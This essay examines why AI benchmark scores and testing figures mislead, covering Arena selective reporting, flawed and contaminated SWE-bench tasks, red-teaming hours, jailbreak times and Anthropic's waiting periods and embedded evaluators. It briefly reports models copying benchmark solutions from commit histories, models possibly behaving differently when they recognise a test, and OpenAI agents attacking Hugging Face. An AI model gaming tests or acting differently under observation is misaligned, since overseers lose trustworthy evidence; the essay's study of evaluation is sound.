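Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an experimental version of one model, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it was not the version that people could download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matches. It said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced on the blog of software developer Willison (2025). LMArena then tested the released version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version was in 32nd place on 12 April. It added that score differences between models were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may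 exaggerate the difference in quality.

A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

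The experimental model's high score may have accurately measured how much visitors liked it, but readers took the score as belonging to a different model, and more votes would not have solved this problem.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Companies whose models appear on Arena also learn what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of matches, whereas no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that open models make up 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard, not the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the paper. The gap arises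 mostly because the paper's lowest figure, 8.9 per cent, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight ones brings it to 38.6 per cent.

Prompt data is valuable partly because prompts recur, and about 7 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a company could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, using another AI model to compare their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

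| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the test rather than a general skill. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about votes on the live site. The researchers defend their use of ArenaHard by citing a 98.6 per cent correlation between its scores and Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own data.

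The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear, because practice at answering people's questions could make a model better at conversation in general without teaching it more chemistry or law. A different test of conversation would have distinguished overfitting to Arena from general improvement. The experiment does show that access to Arena data can greatly raise scores on a closely related test, but not that any particular company used the data this way.

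### What Arena changed

In its first public reply to the paper, Arena said it only publishes the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison, who thought the reply skipped the paper's main point. The operators also said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. An earlier version of the policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did allow anonymous testing of unreleased models. But after the paper came out, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider could test several variants, which suggests that smaller companies could easily have missed that option.

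In September 2025, LMArena (2025) put that permission in its policy, along with a public list of retired models. It also began marking scores from pre-release votes as preliminary until the model had collected "enough fresh votes". The policy doesn't give a number, although LMArena had earlier proposed 2,000 fresh votes for any model whose developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

By April 2026, Arena's rules also addressed what had happened with Llama 4. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score listed before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

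Arena now also shows uncertainty by listing, next to each model's rank, the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above the model's own. Two models with overlapping ranges count as tied, so readers can see that a lead of a few points means little.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to take stronger measures by limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time and permanently publishing every variant's score, but Arena did neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. The fresh votes reduce the statistical inflation, but readers still can't tell whether a score belongs to a company's only variant or the best of 27.

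### How tests score a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, scores models by running tests on their code instead of collecting votes. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, along with tests that passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't given the tests, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

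The tests for each SWE-bench task were written for one particular fix, so a different but correct fix can fail them. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon routinely included scores on this version in their product announcements. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the Verified tasks had serious flaws.

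### OpenAI's audits

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

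In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, tries to import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution fails if it gives the function a different name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer fixed all three at once. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

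The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model found them hard. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the full number may be higher because the other 362 were not audited. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent, less than 3 points above the best model at the time, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a very good model from a better one.

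OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was introduced around Django 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task, trying to draw out details that could only have come from training. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of official solutions or task descriptions, in some cases word for word.

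GPT-5 could see the solutions, so it could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The results are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many points each model gained or that anyone cheated. The projects are public, and developers train on public code because it makes models better at programming.

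OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' work judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent.

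Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, incomplete descriptions or misleading instructions. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, more than twice as often as the agents did. The earlier audit was unlikely to find many such cases because it covered only problems that a model had often failed.

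The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, which is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks making up at least 8 per cent of the benchmark by the agent review's count, or 14 per cent by the engineers'. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only 4.1 per cent of tasks by the agent review's count and 9.4 per cent by the engineers'. In the other cases, the model must have guessed what a faulty test checked for or known it already. It could have found this in the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the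 benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from these histories.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Even a sound test checks only whether the code works. Maintainers also want readable code that follows their project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches were by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch or request changes, without being told who or what had written it.

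METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than those from the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the issue. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool.

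METR cautions that the models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. Models released since then may do better. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' scores were also rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR included only the best models of their time.

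METR's assumption that the tests almost never reject a good patch seems to conflict with OpenAI's count of overly strict tests, which implies that at least 10 per cent of the benchmark can reject correct work. To check its assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. But METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, and 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. The tests may therefore be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on many others.

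### Telling the faults apart

These cases involve four different faults, which need different checks.

| Fault | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Too high | Test the released model again with fresh votes or tasks |
| Exposure in training | Too high | Try to draw out the official solutions; compare scores on newer tasks |
| Faulty tests | Too low if the tests are too strict, too high if they check too little | Have engineers read the tests along with passed and failed attempts |
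| Correct score for too narrow a task | Accurate, but readers infer too much from it | Ask people who do the real work to judge the output |

Only selective reporting requires a deliberate choice, and even then a company may just be looking for its best product. Exposure to the answers can be gaming, if a developer trains on them on purpose, but it also happens by accident as public solutions spread. The faulty tests were in the benchmark from the start, although they mattered less when the best models solved only a fifth of the problems. People misinterpret the score for a narrow task when they read "passes the tests on 60 per cent of these issues" as "can do 60 per cent of a programmer's work".

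Overly strict tests and exposure to solutions also interact. A model that has seen the pylint solution can use the function name `get_annotation`, which matters more than skill on that task. Repairing the test would therefore also remove some of the advantage of exposure. The two faults can also reverse the order of two models when a strict test lowers one model's score and exposure raises the other's, even if the average score looks about right.

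### Whether scores still track progress

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all this and still argue that scores show broad progress. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro supports them. By OpenAI's counts, at most 34 per cent of its tasks are broken, so at least 23 of the 57 points gained in eight months came from tasks that OpenAI did not find to be broken, though exposure may have contributed to that gain. METR also says that its results don't mean benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

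Combining many benchmarks gives some protection against a fault in any one. The Epoch Capabilities Index ranked the released version of Llama 4 Maverick 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. A reader of the index would not have mistaken Maverick for the second-best model in the world. Maverick's score is 132, and the best model now scores 173. Luck or selective reporting on a single leaderboard could not plausibly produce a difference that large across so many tests.

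A combined index can't correct a fault that most of its components share. Several of the benchmarks on Epoch AI's page, such as a mathematics test and sets of visual puzzles, have answers that a program can check. Averaging their scores won't show whether a model writes code that other people would want to maintain. If developers train on public solutions to many benchmarks, the average rises along with the individual scores.

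METR used the same reviews to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
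| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both measures rank the newest model first and the oldest last, but GPT-5 is second on the automated tests and tied for last in the maintainers' column. METR found that it wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. The automated tests overstate the newest model's time horizon about sixfold, though METR warns that these estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time. The results still suggest that a benchmark can show large improvements over time but be a poor guide to which of two similar models is better, or how much useful work either can do. A law or safety policy that sets a pass mark depends on the absolute score, which is the least reliable part of the result.

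### Remedies that people have tried

SWE-bench Verified was the product of an audit in which three experts reviewed each problem, but it still contained at least 82 flawed problems. Later audits caught more because the auditors could study how strong models failed, which nobody could do in 2024. AI agents have also made audits cheaper. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the agents' findings were more conservative than the engineers', but the two groups agreed on the type of fault in 74 per cent of cases. These audits still come after companies have been publishing the scores for months.

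Retiring a benchmark stops companies from advertising meaningless improvements on it, but the replacement may have the same faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation five months later. It had found fewer and milder signs of exposure in SWE-Bench Pro than in the earlier benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete official solution. But both benchmarks take their tests from real projects, whose programmers wrote each test to check one particular code change.

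OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write private tasks specifically for testing models. It points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Private tasks are harder to train on, and human graders can notice problems that an automated test would miss. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of faults OpenAI found in public ones, so they have to trust whoever holds the tasks. Human grading is also slow and expensive, and the graders will disagree, as METR's maintainers did about nearly a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted.

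## Counting evaluations, testing hours and waiting days

A benchmark score measures how a model performed. Developers and government institutes also publish figures that measure only how much testing they did, such as the number of models they evaluated, the hours testers spent or the days they had access to a model. In late 2026 Anthropic added a count of the days it holds a model back.

### Hours and days in published reports

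When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its announcement mentioned 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners such as the American and British governments' AI testing institutes. The system card, a technical report released with the model, reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. The two figures presumably cover different groups of testers, but someone who read only the announcement would think much less testing had been done than someone who read only the system card. Both totals also count an hour of shallow testing the same as an hour of deep testing, and as the invented quota example showed, testers can spend more hours and find fewer flaws.

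Totals from government institutes have the same weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, but a day's work on each would give the same total as a month's. The report's jailbreak times are more useful. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests) in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. Hours in a system card usually measure how long the testers were paid to try, but these times measure how well the models resisted, because timing stopped when the testers succeeded.

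In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months before. Some testers had less than a week for o3, whereas testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

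Both accounts can be true. Automation shortens the time it takes to run an existing test, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. It helps much less with dangers that nobody has written a test for, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people were still finding such dangers after two months.

The Commission published the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. An appendix to its safety and security chapter says evaluation teams should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, depending on the size of the risk and the novelty of the method. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a company can argue for less. The appendix also calls for suitable access to the model, information about it, computing power and engineering support. This is sensible,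 because testers would learn little about what the model knows from 20 days with a version that refuses every dangerous question.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that would produce n clean tests only 5 per cent of the time:

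(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is therefore 0.1 per cent. This is a real but modest finding for a product with many users, because a model that fails once in 1,000 requests of this kind would fail about 1,000 times in a million.

The tests also have to be independent, and safety tests seldom are. Testers often write one harmful request and then reword it, translate it or put it in a different story. A model that refuses the original will probably refuse most of the variants for the same reason. Suppose the 3,000 tests form 30 families of 100, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations such a sample is worth:

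effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the size of each family and r is the correlation within it, so

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 59

The upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to 3/59, or about 5 per cent. Writing more variants per family hardly helps. With 1,000 in each, the tester would run 30,000 tests, but the effective number would be 60. If the tester instead divided the original 3,000 tests into 300 families of 10, they would be equivalent to 545 independent tests, and the bound would be 0.55 per cent. Readers learn far more from a developer that reports both the number of tests and the number of families than from one that only reports a larger number of tests.

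The formula comes from the study of averages, so it is only approximate when there are no failures. A bigger problem is that results with no failures contain no information about the correlation r, so the tester has to take it from earlier models that did fail, or guess it.

The same rule applies to hours if testers find flaws at a steady rate. Two experiments at Anthropic show what it can and cannot support. In early 2025 the company reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype safeguard called constitutional classifiers, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The upper bound is therefore 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Anthropic then put a revised version online, which refused fewer harmless questions, and invited the public to attack it. In about 3,700 hours, four participants got through all eight levels of the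 challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

It would have been wrong to conclude from the 3,000 hours that no universal jailbreak existed. Even if the safeguard had stayed the same, the earlier result was compatible with three or four of them in the next 3,700 hours. The company had also changed the safeguard, so part of the earlier evidence no longer applied. This often happens in AI because developers keep adjusting models after testing ends.

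Attackers also choose their requests, whereas the bound assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the model will face. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and then even a large and varied set of clean results would be weak evidence of how they behave in use.

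### What a report needs besides the total

The number of evaluations leaves out most of what determines whether a test result means anything. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, sets out what a developer should disclose. This includes which threat a test relates to, how the testers graded answers, which version of the model they used, with which tools and safeguards, and how human experts or novices do on the same questions. The developer should also explain how it got from the results to its conclusion, including what result would have led to a different conclusion.

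That last item matters most. Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025 and concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. The models often did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies usually did not explain why such scores were compatible with safety. Adding more tests wouldn't fix such a report. STREAM can't guarantee good testing, since a company could disclose every item about a weak test, but an expert could then see the weakness.

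METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further, because METR can ask for evidence that the company left out. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating its own research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. Only the first of these is a matter of quantity, and a larger sample would have made the results more precise without correcting the framing.

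### Anthropic's waiting days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out measures for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026) wants a law to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the period much longer.

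Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the period starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

A wait could help in two ways. It slows the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, even if no one does any work during the two weeks. It also gives people time to study the new model before relying on it, but this helps only if they use the time to do so.

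#### How much a wait slows things down

The slowing depends on how often new models arrive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. At that pace, roughly one every six weeks, a 14-day wait would leave capability researchers using a model older than the best one for a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind, and two behind for 43 per cent of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would be two behind most of the time and occasionally three.

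In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. The table gives his median delays to two milestones.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
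| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large, and the forecasts rest on assumptions about a process that nobody has yet observed. They suggest that the waits don't add up. Waiting fourteen days after each of ten models would total 140 days, but the estimated delay to the first milestone is about the length of a single wait. This is presumably because research continues with the previous model during each wait, so progress falls slightly behind schedule instead of stopping.

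His figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that released ten small upgrades to its own researchers, none of them significant alone, might never have to wait. It could also let researchers use an almost finished model before completing its training, since Anthropic's 14 days start when training ends. Nobody has accused Anthropic of doing either, but a law would have to prevent both.

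A wait can also overlap with time that would have passed anyway. If Anthropic needs 10 days after training to clear a model for internal use, a 14-day wait delays capability research by only 4 days. The company hasn't published how long clearance normally takes, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 14 days are extra delay.

#### What would have to happen during the wait

To serve the second purpose, people would have to run tests that they could not have run during training, check whether their monitoring catches the new model's misbehaviour, and report to somebody who can extend the wait. Otherwise the model goes into use on day 15 whatever they have found. The proposed law comes closer to this than Anthropic's trial, because an agency could extend the period. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according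 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That is true, but it is an argument about speed. Fourteen days may be too short to find out much. The EU's 20 business days (four weeks) cover a normal evaluation, whereas evaluators here would be looking for problems in the company's most capable model.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody has promised to check the 14-day wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. The exemption for safety work makes checking harder, because better methods for supervising a model can also make it more useful, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. An auditor could check the wait using the date training ended, a log of every job that used the model and a sample of those jobs to see what they were for. These are ordinary business records,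 so a 14-day rule is much easier to verify than a claim about testing quality, but so far only Anthropic has the records.

#### The six-week delay and the 18,000 fixes

Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Lifland's median estimate is that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The later run can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime, so those capabilities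 arrive much less than six weeks late.

The delay may matter more for security than for speed, since no safeguard works on a stolen model. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which is a better safeguard than a fixed number of weeks. It would be better still if Anthropic had published what would satisfy it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pre-training starts. It also notes that Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes it likely that the delay is real, but it doesn't show how the company used the time.

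Anthropic reports that it found and fixed 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is the hardest of these numbers to interpret, and it could mean that the company's security is now excellent or that it had been poor. The figure has no breakdown by severity, so it may count outdated settings on an unused machine alongside flaws that would have let a spy copy a model. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry, which suggests that it partly reflects better searching.

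The most important unknown is how many issues remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks, and security teams can use the same method. Suppose a second team searches the systems as they were before the repairs and finds 1,000 issues, 900 of which are among the 18,000. The estimated total is

18,000 × 1,000 / 900 = 20,000

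so about 2,000 would remain. If only 300 of the second team's issues were already on the list, the estimate would be 60,000, and 42,000 would remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams with similar AI tools would tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the total look too low. Even so, a second search of 1,000 issues would say more about Anthropic's security than the first 18,000 do alone.

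### Evaluators with access

An outsider can ask to see what the developer sees instead of asking for more figures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo argues that this can't detect harm a model does inside the company months earlier, or show whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack arose well before release, so in Apollo's view no amount of testing on the final version would have caught it.

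In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without approval, though Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic removed too much.

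Not every outside evaluator has these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrower checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A company that reported only its number of outside evaluators would be counting these very different arrangements together.

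Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what its evaluators know. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right that six people will miss a lot, but they can choose where to look after seeing the internal evidence, which a much larger group with access only to the finished model can't do.

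#### METR's review of Anthropic's research speed

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This review was separate from the embedded team and had begun earlier, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. That staffing comes to around 1,100 working hours, an eighth of the red-teaming hours in GPT-5's system card.

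METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

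Access mattered because several of the models in the calculation were unreleased. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. METR could also see Anthropic's computing data, which made it confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

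Staff gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. A developer who wanted to impress readers, or a critic who wanted to alarm them, could have quoted the 12 and left out the 1.9.

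METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The evidence suggests that Anthropic has probably sped up a good deal, but it doesn't establish that the factor is 1.9.

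METR's access also exposed a problem with reporting a figure only as below a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR saw gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

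The public statement accurately reported the central estimate, but it was misleading because the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But it also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a conclusion no outsider could have reached from the public report.

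#### What readers have to take on trust

For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has with the embedded team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially harmful and show other developers how to go faster.

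That is a reasonable worry, and it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR is more disinterested. It takes no payment from Anthropic, though it uses the company's models for free and depends on its goodwill for access. Its main conclusion was also unwelcome for a company about to sell shares while calling for a slowdown. But METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and other experts can't suggest another interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. A second evaluator with the same access would help, much as a second search for security flaws would.

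Access can also become a proxy, for example if a company advertised its six embedded evaluators but sent them to meetings where no decisions were made. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that developers are already giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators could reveal such limits by publishing how many of their requests the company refused or delayed, and whether any refusal affected a conclusion.

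### The argument against oversight by measurement

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that better tests alone can't fix these problems. The essay holds that Goodhart's law applies to all benchmarks and audits, so a harder test that replaces a worn-out one will inevitably decay too. It calls on oversight bodies to make the condition of their own instruments a main object of study.

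They propose three principles. Under "reflexive oversight", rules would specify how people make and review decisions instead of setting a numerical target. "Metrics pluralism" means keeping several measures that constrain one another, without merging them into a single score. "Learning from metric decay" means treating a failing benchmark as evidence about the industry. Signs of failure include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so it would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked.

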